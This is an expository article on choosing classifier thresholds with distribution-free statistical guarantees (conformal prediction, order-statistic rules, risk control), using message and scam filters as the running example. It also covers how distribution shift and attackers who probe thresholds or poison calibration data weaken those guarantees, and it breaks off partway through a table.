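# Setting classifier thresholds with distribution-free guarantees when attackers can change the inputs

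## What is a decision threshold, and what does a guarantee on it promise?

A decision threshold is the cut-off that turns a classifier's numerical output into an action. Spam filters, fraud detectors and the filters that screen requests to AI models mostly use a trained model to give each input a number, then compare that number with a cut-off to decide whether the input passes. For a given model, the cut-off determines how many innocent users the system stops and how many attacks get through. Statistical methods can use a sample of labelled examples to choose a cut-off that provably keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. The proofs assume little about the data except that new inputs resemble the sample, but an attacker has good reason to submit inputs that don't.

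### A filter for messages

Take a filter that reads incoming messages. Each message x gets a score s(x), where higher means more suspicious, and the filter flags x when s(x) exceeds the threshold t. It can go wrong by flagging a benign message or by letting a harmful one through. The share of benign messages that it flags is the false positive rate, and the share of harmful messages that it fails to flag is the miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate. With S for the score of a randomly drawn message:

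FPR(t) = P(S > t | benign)

Miss(t) = P(S ≤ t | harmful)

Raising t lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate, so lowering both requires a score that better separates the two classes. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set a threshold for a ready-made toxicity model on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. They allowed a false positive rate of 10%, and the filter caught 70% of the toxic comments, a miss rate of 30%.

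Each rate is a fraction of its own class, so neither depends on how common attacks are. The overall error rate does, because it is the sum of the two class error rates, each weighted by the frequency of its class (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*). If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that never flags anything has an overall error rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 100%.

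Building the filter requires three separate sets of labelled messages: a training set to fit the model, a calibration set to choose t, and a test set to measure how well the finished filter performs. The calibration and test messages are kept out of training because the model may fit quirks of its training messages, and its scores on those would then not be a reliable guide to its scores on new ones. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, divided a public collection of 4,601 emails into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

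Only one class of the calibration sample counts towards each error rate: benign messages for the false positive rate, and harmful ones for the miss rate. In each case, n is the number of messages in that class. Pooling the classes can push the error rate for one of them above the target. In an experiment by Vovk, a procedure returned a set of plausible labels for each email, and an error was a set that left out the true label. When the procedure was calibrated at 5% on both classes together, it erred on average on 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate calibration, the figures were 5.1% and 5.2%. Spam filtering usually needs separate calibration anyway, because losing a legitimate email does more harm than letting in an occasional piece of spam. Vovk considers it reasonable to set a small limit on the error rate for legitimate email, then make the error rate for spam as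 low as that limit allows.

### Calibrated probabilities are something else

The word "calibration" has another meaning in machine learning. A model's probabilities are calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the condition as f(X) ≈ P(Y = 1 | f(X)), where f(X) is the model's output and Y = 1 here means that the message is harmful.

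Filters that meet this condition can still have very different error rates at the same threshold. Suppose that 10,000 messages include 1,000 harmful ones. Filter A gives a score of 0.8 to 1,000 messages, of which 800 are harmful. Filter B gives 0.8 to only 100 messages, of which 80 are harmful. Each filter gives all other messages a single low score equal to the share of harmful messages among them, so both are perfectly calibrated. With t set at 0.5, Filter A flags about 2.2% of the 9,000 benign messages and misses 20% of the harmful ones. Filter B flags about 0.2% of the benign messages and misses 92% of the harmful ones.

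A threshold does not require calibrated probabilities. Squaring calibrated scores turns 0.8 into 0.64, which is no longer the probability of an attack, but the messages keep their order, so a threshold of 0.25 flags exactly the messages that 0.5 flagged before. Tong and colleagues therefore accept "strict probabilities or uncalibrated numeric values" as scores. Calibration can also fail when attacks become more or less common. If they become half as common while the messages within each class stay the same, a score of 0.8 no longer means an 80% chance of an attack, but the threshold's false positive rate and miss rate do not change.

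An operator cannot rely on the model's own probabilities to give the error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates treat these probabilities as a heuristic, possibly overfitted to the training data, and use held-out examples to correct for that.

### Exchangeable data, and what "distribution-free" leaves out

Some link has to exist between the calibration sample and the messages still to come. The usual minimum is exchangeability: a sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example with two quantities, each either 0 or 1. Read 1 as a high score and 0 as a low one, for two messages:

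| | Second message low | Second message high |
|---|---|---|
| First message low | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| First message high | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Swapping the two messages leaves the table unchanged, so their scores are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a high score for one message makes a low score for the other more likely. Each message has a 1/2 chance of a high score, so under independence every cell would be 1/4. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and so is a random sample drawn without replacement from a fixed file. Scores that drift upward from month to month are not exchangeable.

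If a new benign score is exchangeable with n benign calibration scores, and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. With 99 calibration messages, the chance that the new one scores higher than all of them is exactly 1 in 100. This result is called distribution-free because it holds whether the scores follow a bell curve or have ten peaks. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, such results don't require the distribution to be smooth or parametric, or the model to be accurate, and they hold at any sample size.

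"Distribution-free" means that the data may follow any distribution, provided it is the same in calibration and in use. The guarantee does not ensure that the threshold is useful. If the scores are pure noise, a threshold with a false positive rate of 5% is valid but catches only 5% of the attacks. A good benchmark result is also weak evidence that the same-distribution condition holds in service. Vovk shuffled the emails before dividing them, which makes the calibration and test parts exchangeable by construction. In service, the threshold is calibrated on past messages and applied to later ones, which may follow a different distribution.

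### Two guarantees

A different calibration sample would have given a different threshold. So t is itself random, and with it FPR(t), the share of all future benign messages that the chosen threshold will flag. The marginal guarantee averages over this randomness. For the score S of a new benign message,

P(S > t) ≤ α, which is the same as E[FPR(t)] ≤ α.

Here α is the target, the highest error rate that the user will accept, and the probability covers the calibration sample and the new message together. The high-probability guarantee brings in a second number, the failure probability δ, and bounds the true error rate of the threshold actually chosen:

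P(FPR(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

This outer probability is over calibration samples alone. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, at most 5% of calibration samples produce a threshold that flags more than 1% of benign messages. The same two statements apply to the miss rate, with harmful messages in place of benign ones.

The difference between the marginal and high-probability guarantees matters most to an operator who draws one calibration sample, sets one threshold and uses it for a year. Suppose a procedure gives a false positive rate of 4% for nine calibration samples in ten and 14% for the tenth. The average is 5%, so the procedure meets the marginal guarantee at α = 5%, but an operator who draws the bad sample flags 14% of benign messages all year. The marginal guarantee limits the average false positive rate over repeated calibrations, which is useful to a vendor who calibrates filters for hundreds of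 clients. An operator with a single filter needs to know whether its threshold is acceptable, so the high-probability guarantee is more relevant. That guarantee also applies to the procedure, however, and the operator cannot tell whether their own sample belongs to the fraction δ for which it may fail.

With 1,000 calibration examples and a marginal target of 10%, the true error rate of a single threshold is typically between 8% and 12%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. When Vovk repeated the email experiment over eight random splits with a target of 5%, the error on the test emails ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of that variation comes from the limited size of the test set, which had 1,000 emails, and from randomness in the training method, rather than from the calibration sample. Vovk reports that other random seeds usually produced fewer errors.

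The stronger guarantee requires a stronger assumption and a somewhat stricter threshold, though the difference in threshold shrinks as n grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent draws and point out that exchangeability is not enough, because the distribution of calibration scores must approach the true one as the sample grows. A thousand copies of one randomly chosen message are exchangeable, but they contain no more information than a single message. Calibrating on mass mailings, which contain many near-duplicates, causes a milder form of this problem.

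Both guarantees apply to averages over a whole class of messages, not to any particular kind of message within it. In Vovk's pooled experiment, the error averaged 6.7% on emails with few dollar signs and 2.9% on those with many. Senders who can choose what kind of message to write can pick the kind on which the filter makes the most errors.

These ideas are older than machine learning. In 1941 Samuel Wilks published a method for setting tolerance limits, which are bounds computed from a sample and meant to contain a stated share of the population. Abraham Wald and John Tukey extended it later in the decade. Classical theory had two kinds of tolerance region, one with a guarantee on the average share and one with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and Vladimir Vovk matches them to the two guarantees above. Neyman-Pearson testing, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, caps one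 type of error and minimises the other, and Tong and colleagues extended this approach to any classifier that produces a score. Between 1996 and 1999, Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new score among earlier ones. The version with a separate calibration sample followed in 2002, and Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal prediction" in 2003.

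### Three ways in which the messages can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the calibration sample and the distribution of the inputs the classifier receives in use. For a message filter, it takes three forms, which worsen different error rates and need different remedies.

Benign traffic can change and push the false positive rate above α even without an attacker. For example, when a shop starts selling gift cards, its customers begin to write about codes and payments in words that used to mark a scam, so benign scores rise. A bound on the miss rate is unaffected because it is calibrated on harmful messages. If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, they can use the methods Angelopoulos and Bates describe, which give more weight to the calibration examples most like the new inputs. Otherwise, they can recalibrate on a fresh sample, which works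 at least until the traffic changes again.

The mix of attacks can change even when each individual attack stays the same. Suppose the filter misses 2% of phishing messages and 20% of investment scams. If nine in ten attacks are phishing and the rest are investment scams, the overall miss rate is 3.8%. If the two become equally common, it rises to 11%, although the filter treats each message as before. The bound on the miss rate then no longer holds, but the one on the false positive rate still does.

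An attacker can also edit a message after learning the threshold, often just by sending variants and noting which ones arrive. Like a change in the mix, this raises the miss rate without affecting benign messages, but for a different reason. Both guarantees assume that nobody consults t before choosing the next message, and this attacker does. If attackers can bring every attack message's score just below t, the miss rate is 100%, however large the calibration sample was. Recalibrating on the edited messages lowers t, but attackers can then edit their messages again. To get a guarantee that holds against such attackers, the designer has to state an attack class, the set of changes to an input that the attacker is assumed able to make, and allow for the worst of them before choosing t.

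## How does a calibration sample give a threshold whose error rate holds with high probability?

Lowering the threshold until a share α of the benign calibration messages score above it often gives a true false positive rate above α. Tong and colleagues showed this on simulated data, for which they could work out the true rate. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them benign. Benign scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and attack scores from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. In each data set they took the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the benign examples. Its true false positive rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the error over five parts of the benign sample, did no better.

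The simulation involved no training, so the result comes from chance rather than overfitting. The top few benign scores vary from sample to sample, so a threshold with no safety margin is too low about half the time. The binomial distribution gives the exact size of the margin needed to make this unlikely.

### The order-statistic rule

The rule sorts the n benign calibration scores from lowest to highest and sets t = S(k), the k-th lowest score, where k depends only on n, α and δ. Statisticians call S(k) the k-th order statistic. To find k, suppose that the calibration scores are independent draws from the distribution of future benign scores, with no ties. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of future benign messages exceed. We don't know q, but the argument works as long as q exists.

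1. The threshold S(k) has a true false positive rate above α exactly when S(k) lies below q.
2. S(k) lies below q exactly when at least k of the n calibration scores do, which leaves at most n − k of them above q.
3. Each calibration score has a chance α of lying above q, independently of the others. The number above q therefore follows the binomial distribution Bin(n, α), like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α.

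It follows that

P(FPR(S(k)) > α) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ n − k).

The right-hand side contains only known quantities and shrinks as k grows. The rule takes the smallest k that brings it down to δ or less, because any larger k would let more attacks through without improving the guarantee. Tong and colleagues train on one part of the data, then set the threshold on benign examples left out of training. They call this procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. On the simulated data sets, with δ at 5%, the rule kept the true error rate below 5% at least 95% of the time.

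The same argument bounds the miss rate, using attack examples and counting up from the lowest score. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a package for the statistical language R, finds the largest k for which P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ and flags every message that scores at or above the k-th lowest of the n attack scores. With 1,000 attack examples, α at 1% and δ at 5%, k is 5, so the filter misses four of the calibration attacks.

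An operator who wants both guarantees can compute both thresholds, allowing each a failure probability of δ/2. The false positive rate meets its target at or above the benign threshold, and the miss rate meets its target at or below the attack threshold. If these ranges overlap, any t in the overlap meets both targets with probability at least 1 − δ. Often the ranges don't overlap. In the simulation above, 5% of benign scores lie above 1.645 and 5% of attack scores lie below 0.355, so no threshold could hold both rates at 5%, however much calibration data the operator had.

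Yang and colleagues also cover filters with more than two outcomes. Suppose a filter blocks the worst messages, sends doubtful ones to a reviewer and passes the rest, with a separate score and threshold for blocking and for review. A doubtful message is wrongly passed only if it scores below both thresholds. If the blocking threshold stops 40% of doubtful messages, the review threshold can miss about α/0.6 of the remaining 60%, rather than α. The package sets the thresholds in order of priority and relaxes each later target in this way, less an allowance for sampling error in the estimated remaining share.

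### One thousand benign messages

With n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, ten calibration scores lie above q on average. The chance that four or fewer do is 2.9%, which is below δ, while the chance that five or fewer do is 6.6%, which is above it. The rule therefore leaves four scores above the threshold, so t is the 996th-lowest score.

The marginal guarantee needs a smaller margin. A new benign score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so its chance of exceeding S(k) is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). That is at most α when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so Angelopoulos and Bates round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to get k. Here (n + 1)(1 − α) is 990.99, so t is the 991st score.

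| How t is set | Threshold | Benign calibration scores above t | Average true false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rate equal to α | 990th | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Marginal conformal rule | 991st | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| One rank too low | 995th | 5 | 0.60% | 6.6% |
| Order-statistic rule | 996th | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |

The marginal rule gives an average false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate still exceeds 1% for nearly half of the operators who use it. The order-statistic rule reduces that share to 2.9%. The share is below the 5% limit, rather than exactly at it, because ranks are whole numbers and using the 995th score would put it slightly over. The resulting filter flags, on average, half as many benign messages as the operator would have allowed, so it misses some attacks that a threshold with a false-positive rate of exactly 1% would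 have caught.

The figures in the last two columns come from a result of Vovk's. The true rate at S(k) varies from one calibration sample to another, following a Beta distribution (a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1) with parameters n + 1 − k and k. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, derive from this that the relative spread of the true rate under the marginal rule is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). The spread therefore depends on nα, the expected number of benign calibration scores above the ideal threshold. With a thousand messages and a 1% target, that number is about ten, and the true rate typically differs from its average by about a third of that average.

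A well-known alternative is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between the sample rate and the true rate at every threshold at once. In the form that Bates and colleagues give, the bound on the gap is

√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

or about 4.3 percentage points for n = 1,000 and δ = 5%. Even a threshold above every benign calibration score would then have a certified rate of only 4.3%, so the inequality cannot support a 1% target with this sample. The margin has the same width everywhere, and it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the sample rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Near a rate of 1% the standard deviation is only 0.3 points.

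Bounds that hold at every threshold are useful when the operator chooses the target α after looking at the calibration scores. The order-statistic rule assumes that α was fixed beforehand, so its guarantee does not cover someone who first looks at how many attacks each threshold would catch and then picks a target. Bates and colleagues cover this case with a bound based on a generalised Simes inequality, which is tight at low false positive rates and loose at high ones. For 1,000 messages, a 1% target and δ at 5%, this bound puts the threshold at the 998th score, two ranks higher than the order-statistic rule does, which seems a reasonable trade for being able to choose the target afterwards.

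### The smallest usable sample

The strictest threshold that the order-statistic rule can return is the highest calibration score, k = n. This threshold fails when all n scores lie below q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. If this probability exceeds δ, the sample is too small for the rule to return a threshold. The rule therefore needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). The marginal rule only needs (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1.

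| Target α | Order-statistic rule, δ = 5% | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

A target error rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many examples. Lowering δ has a smaller effect. At a 1% target, reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% raises the minimum from 299 examples to 688.

At the minimum sample size, the guarantee holds but the threshold is overly strict. With 299 benign messages and a 1% target, the true rate averages 0.33%. It averages 0.50% with 1,000 messages and about 0.84% with 10,000, where the rule leaves 83 scores above t. Tong and colleagues saw the same effect in a second simulation with six kinds of classifier. At a 5% target, the true rate averaged about 2.8% for all six, and between 2.0% and 3.6% of the thresholds had a true rate above 5%. With about 250 benign calibration examples, the formula leaves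 six scores above the threshold and gives almost the same average, 7/251 or 2.8%.

Benign messages are usually plentiful, so the minimum sample size matters more for the miss rate, which needs labelled attacks. The same problem arises wherever the class to protect is rare. For example, Tong and colleagues apply their algorithm to forecasting state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations that include 60 onsets. The algorithm uses half of the 60 for training, and the other 30 are too few to guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% at δ = 10%. Generating more attack examples helps only if they are independent draws from the attacks the filter will meet, and thousands of variants written from a dozen templates are not independent.

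### Conformal p-values

An operator can also apply the marginal rule one message at a time, without naming a threshold. The conformal p-value of a message x is its rank among the benign calibration scores, counted from the top and put on a scale from 0 to 1:

p(x) = (1 + number of benign calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If four of 1,000 benign messages score at least as high as x, then p(x) = 5/1,001, or about 0.5%. If no scores tie, p for a new benign message is equally likely to be any multiple of 1/(n + 1) up to 1, so it falls at or below α with probability at most α. Flagging messages with p ≤ 1% means flagging those that score above the 991st lowest benign score.

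A p-value of 0.5% does not mean the message has a 0.5% chance of being benign. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter flags 1% of benign messages and 70% of attacks. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 999 benign messages and 70 attacks, so 93% of the flagged messages are benign.

P-values put different scores on a common scale and allow decisions about whole batches. But all the p-values in a batch depend on one calibration sample, so if that sample's benign scores happen to be low, every p-value comes out too small. Fisher's combination test, a standard method for detecting whether a batch contains any attack, adds up −2 log p over the batch and compares the sum with what independent p-values would give. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two conformal p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates over a large batch. With a batch three times the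 size of a large calibration sample and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the test raises the alarm on 20.5% of purely benign batches. For the worst tenth of calibration samples, it does so on at least 71.7%.

Other batch methods still work despite the dependence. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values of a batch, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most jα/m, and flags those j messages. It is meant to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of benign messages among those flagged, which matters to a team that has to read them all. Bates and colleagues prove that it also keeps this rate at or below α with conformal p-values. However, the guarantee is an average over calibration samples, so a team with an unlucky sample may see a higher rate in batch after batch. Bates and colleagues therefore also derive larger p-values that are valid for all but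 a share δ of calibration samples. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

### Conformal risk control

So far each message has been either an error or not. Some errors are worse than others, though: a blocked bank alert costs a customer more than a blocked newsletter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the marginal guarantee to any loss that has an upper limit B and never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. For false positives, caution means a higher t. Let L_i(t) be the loss on calibration message i at threshold t, and R(t) the average of the n losses. The method takes the lowest t for which

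n/(n + 1) × R(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new message is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a flagged benign message and 0 otherwise, the condition is that the number flagged, plus one, is at most α(n + 1), which is the marginal rule. If a blocked bank alert has a loss of 1 and a blocked newsletter has a loss of 0.1, then with n = 1,000 and α = 0.01 the calibration losses can total at most 9.01, which allows nine blocked alerts or 90 blocked newsletters.

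To prove this, suppose the loss on the new message were also known, and let t′ be the lowest threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. The new loss cannot exceed B, so any threshold that meets the condition above also brings the average of the n + 1 losses to at most α. The chosen t is therefore at least t′, and because losses never increase with t, the new loss at t is no larger than at t′. The value of t′ does not depend on the order of the n + 1 messages. By exchangeability, the new message is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss at t′ equals their average, which is at most α. The condition includes the term B/(n + 1) because the new loss is unknown, and this term shrinks quickly as n grows. If the draws are independent and the losses do not jump at any particular threshold, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1).

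For missed attacks the loss increases with t, so the search runs in the other direction. If attackers spread a harmful request over several messages, those messages are not exchangeable with each other, but whole conversations may be, and the loss can be the share of harmful messages missed in each conversation. The loss can also be the worst result that an attacker could obtain by editing the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a similar loss on images of gut polyps, the share of polyp pixels that a model misses, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the loss on the test images averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many single splits therefore had a loss above 10%, which a marginal guarantee permits.

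### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Bates, Angelopoulos, Lei, Malik and Jordan had already published a high-probability version for graded losses in 2021. They called it risk-controlling prediction sets because they used it to choose sets of plausible labels, but it works equally well for thresholds. For each t, the method computes an upper confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true expected loss for all but a share δ of calibration samples. The search starts at the highest threshold and moves down as long as the bound stays below α.

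If the expected loss only grows as t falls, checking hundreds of thresholds on one sample does not raise the chance of choosing an unsafe one, as repeated checks normally would. This monotonicity means that a single boundary separates the safe thresholds from the unsafe ones. The search can end on the unsafe side only if the bound fails at that boundary, which happens with probability at most δ. For all-or-nothing errors and an exact binomial bound, the method gives the same threshold as before in the running example, the 996th score.

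### Learn then Test, for errors that rise and fall

Some error measures, such as the false discovery rate (the share of flagged messages that are benign), are not monotone in t. Suppose a filter sees 10,000 messages, and security staff often forward known scams to one another as warnings. These benign messages look exactly like attacks and get some of the highest scores. At t = 0.9 the filter flags 40 messages, of which 12 are benign, a false discovery rate of 30%. At t = 0.5 it flags 200, of which 20 are benign, or 10%. At t = 0.2 it flags 600, of which 300 are benign, or 50%. If the target is 20%, the safe thresholds lie in the middle, and a search that starts from the top stops before reaching them.

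The expected-loss guarantee can fail in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs a non-monotone loss for which its own method gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the target. The paper also shows that replacing each loss at t with the worst loss at t or any more cautious setting restores the guarantee, but this is useful only when the loss is already nearly monotone. In the example it would certify nothing, since the poor results at 0.9 would count against every lower threshold.

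*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The operator first fixes a list of candidates. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the true error exceeds α, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. Conformal p-values test messages instead. A multiple-testing procedure then certifies a subset of the candidates, with at most a δ chance of certifying any unsafe threshold. Because the guarantee covers all the certified thresholds together, the operator can use the same data to pick whichever one catches the most attacks.

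For the false positive rate, the p-value is a binomial probability. If m of n benign messages score above t, it is P(Bin(n, α) ≤ m), which with n = 1,000 and α = 1% is 2.9% for m = 4 and 6.6% for m = 5. Losses that can take any value between 0 and 1 need an inequality instead. The simplest is Hoeffding's, which gives p = exp(−2n(α − R)²) when the average loss R is below α. It is of little use for strict targets, since with 1,000 messages and a 1% target, even a sample with no losses has a p-value of 0.82. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper combination of results by Hoeffding and Bentkus. On the running example, it allows at most three benign messages above the threshold, one fewer than the exact binomial rule allows.

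The choice of multiple-testing procedure matters as much. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and δ at 5%, each p-value has to be below 0.005%, and in the running example only thresholds with no benign calibration score above them pass. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The operator chooses an order before seeing the calibration data, tests each candidate in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument doesn't use monotonicity. A bad order only reduces power, meaning that the procedure stops early and certifies fewer thresholds than it could.

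For the filter with the forwarded scams, the operator can start several sequences at different points and divide δ among them. With five starts and δ at 5%, each test uses a level of 1%. At t = 0.5, 20 of the 200 flagged messages are benign. If the true rate were 20%, the probability of a count that low would be below 0.1%, so a sequence that starts there passes its first test and can go on to neighbouring thresholds. Since the false discovery rate depends on how common attacks are, the calibration sample must contain benign and harmful messages in the same proportions as real traffic, and the result no longer holds when those proportions change.

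An operator who only wants to cap the false positive rate or the miss rate of a single threshold doesn't need Learn then Test, because both rates are monotone in t and the order-statistic rule is exact. Learn then Test is needed when the error can both rise and fall as t increases, or when several settings vary at once and have no natural order from risky to cautious.

### Tied scores

Many classifiers produce tied scores. A language model that grades messages from 1 to 5 gives thousands of them the same score, which leaves gaps between the false positive rates that a threshold can achieve. The order-statistic rule remains valid, but Tong and colleagues prove that with ties the binomial expression is an upper bound on the chance of failure rather than its exact value. Suppose the 996th benign score and 60 other benign scores are all 4. The filter then flags only messages graded 5, and its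 true false positive rate may be far below 1%.

The right way to handle a message whose score equals the threshold depends on which error rate is being bounded. To bound the false positive rate, the classifier must let the message pass, and a conformal p-value must count calibration scores equal to the message's score. To bound the miss rate, the classifier must flag the message. Reversing either rule can push the error rate above its bound by as much as the share of messages tied at the threshold.

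Angelopoulos and Bates mention another solution, which is to add a tiny amount of random noise to every score. This breaks the ties and brings the error rate back up close to the target. However, an attacker whose message ties with the threshold can resubmit it until it passes, because each submission gets a fresh random decision.

### Freezing the classifier

These proofs all assume that the scoring function was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration sample. A model trained on the calibration messages tends to score the benign ones lower than new benign messages, so the threshold comes out too low.

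Setting the threshold on the training data can push the error rate far above its target. Tong and colleagues classified tumours from 498 cases of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, by the activity of 43,827 genes. They aimed to misclassify at most 10% of high-risk tumours as lower-risk. When they set the threshold on the training data, a random forest made this error on 53% of the high-risk tumours in the test data. Penalised logistic regression, a simpler model with less capacity to memorise, made it on 20.5%, and naive Bayes on 10.9%. When they set the threshold on examples left out of training, the three rates fell to 5.1%, 4.5% and 1.9%. The opposite error, classifying a lower-risk tumour as high-risk, rose from 0.3% to 12.9% for the random forest and from 18% to 76% for naive Bayes, which was a poor classifier for these data with either threshold.

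Setting examples aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. Tong and colleagues partly offset this by repeating the random split up to 15 times and letting the resulting classifiers vote. In their simulations, a vote over 15 splits exceeded the 5% limit in at most 0.5% of runs, and the rate of the opposite error varied less between runs than with a single split. Their theorem covers only a single split, so the evidence for the vote is experimental.

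Choosing between models on the calibration sample also breaks the condition, and is easier to overlook. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a filter, computes a threshold for each from the same benign messages, and deploys the version that catches the most attacks. Each threshold has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but a threshold that is too low also catches more attacks, so the selection favours versions whose thresholds are too low. The team can divide δ by 20, which for a 1% target raises the minimum sample from 299 to 597 messages, or it can choose the version using other data and calibrate only that version.

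Freezing applies to everything that affects the score. A new prompt for a language model that grades messages, a compressed copy of the weights, or a different way of shortening long messages can each change the scores without changing t. After such a change, the operator has to rescore the calibration messages and recompute t. The operator can reuse the same messages, provided that nobody used them to decide on the change.

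## What happens to the guarantee when the test distribution moves?

Even if operators keep the classifier fixed, the people who write the messages can change what they write. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on which error rate it covers and how much the messages change.

### Which error rate an attacker can change

New or reworded attacks can raise the miss rate, but they don't change the false positive rate. A false positive bound calibrated on benign messages therefore holds against any attacker who can only write attack messages.

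This asymmetry disappears if the attacker can influence benign traffic. A large scam campaign can do this even if nobody intends it, because customers quote the scam in full when they ask their bank about it, and their benign messages get high scores.

An attacker may also be able to tamper with the calibration data. With n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the order-statistic rule sets t at the fifth-highest benign score. If an attacker plants five messages labeled "benign" that score higher than all the real ones, t rises to the lowest of those five scores. The false positive rate falls, but every attack that scores no higher than the new t gets through. Planting low-scoring messages lowers t and raises the false positive rate. If an attacker adds 1,000 of them to the 1,000 real messages, the rule leaves 12 of the 2,000 scores above t. All 12 belong to real messages, so the filter flags about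 1.3% of real benign traffic on average, above the 1% target.

Attackers can also raise the false positive rate indirectly, by sending a wave of reworded scams that leads the operator to lower t by hand. The guarantee does not cover a threshold lower than the one the rule returned.

### No useful threshold holds against every shift

Suppose an operator wants the miss rate to stay below α whatever attack messages arrive. Take any threshold t, and suppose that some harmful message x* has a score of t or less. Let Q be the distribution in which every attack is a copy of x*. Then

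Miss(t) under Q = Q(S ≤ t) = 1.

A single harmful message that passes therefore rules out a guarantee for any α below 1. For the guarantee to hold against every Q, the threshold must lie below the score of every harmful message that anyone could write. The proof does not depend on how the operator chose t, how large the calibration sample was or how good the classifier is. The attacker does not need to know anything about distributions and only has to find x* and send it repeatedly.

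A marginal guarantee is slightly less strict, because t varies from one calibration sample to another. For each harmful message, at least a share 1 − α of calibration samples must give a threshold that flags it. An operator could meet this requirement by ignoring the scores and flagging each message at random with probability 1 − α. At α = 1%, that filter flags 99% of benign messages.

Harmful messages can look like ordinary ones. "Are you free to talk today?" may come from a friend or open an investment scam. If a filter sees only that line, it can't catch every scam that opens with it without also flagging the messages from friends. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on how far the test distribution Q can be from the calibration distribution.

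### What a bounded shift costs

Let P be the distribution of attack messages at calibration and Q their distribution in use. Let A be the set of messages the filter passes, those with s(x) ≤ t. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, P(A) is at most α. The bounds below limit how much larger Q(A) can be than P(A). The same bounds apply to the false positive rate if P and Q are the distributions of benign messages and A is the set of flagged messages.

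The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of messages. Since A is one such set,

Q(A) ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

With α = 1% and a distance of 0.05, the miss rate can reach 6%. This happens if attackers replace 5% of their traffic, all of it messages that the filter catches, with x*.

A limit on the likelihood ratio gives a bound that multiplies α. If no message is more than Γ times as probable under Q as under P, then adding up the probabilities of the messages in A gives

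Q(A) ≤ Γ × P(A) ≤ Γα.

With Γ = 3, a 1% miss rate can rise to 3%.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over messages drawn from Q. If we record only whether each message passed, we throw information away, and that cannot increase the divergence. With z for the miss rate under Q, the divergence between the two pass-or-flag distributions is smallest when P(A) is as large as allowed, so

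z log(z/α) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − α)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

whenever z is above α. The bound on the miss rate is the largest z that satisfies this inequality. For α = 1% and a divergence of 0.05, it is about 5.5%: at z = 0.055 the two terms are 0.094 and −0.044, which add up to 0.05. A cruder route uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), or 0.158 here. That would give a bound of 16.8%.

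| Target α at calibration | Worst miss rate, total variation 0.05 | Worst miss rate, KL divergence 0.05 | Worst miss rate, likelihood ratio at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 20.7% | 30% |
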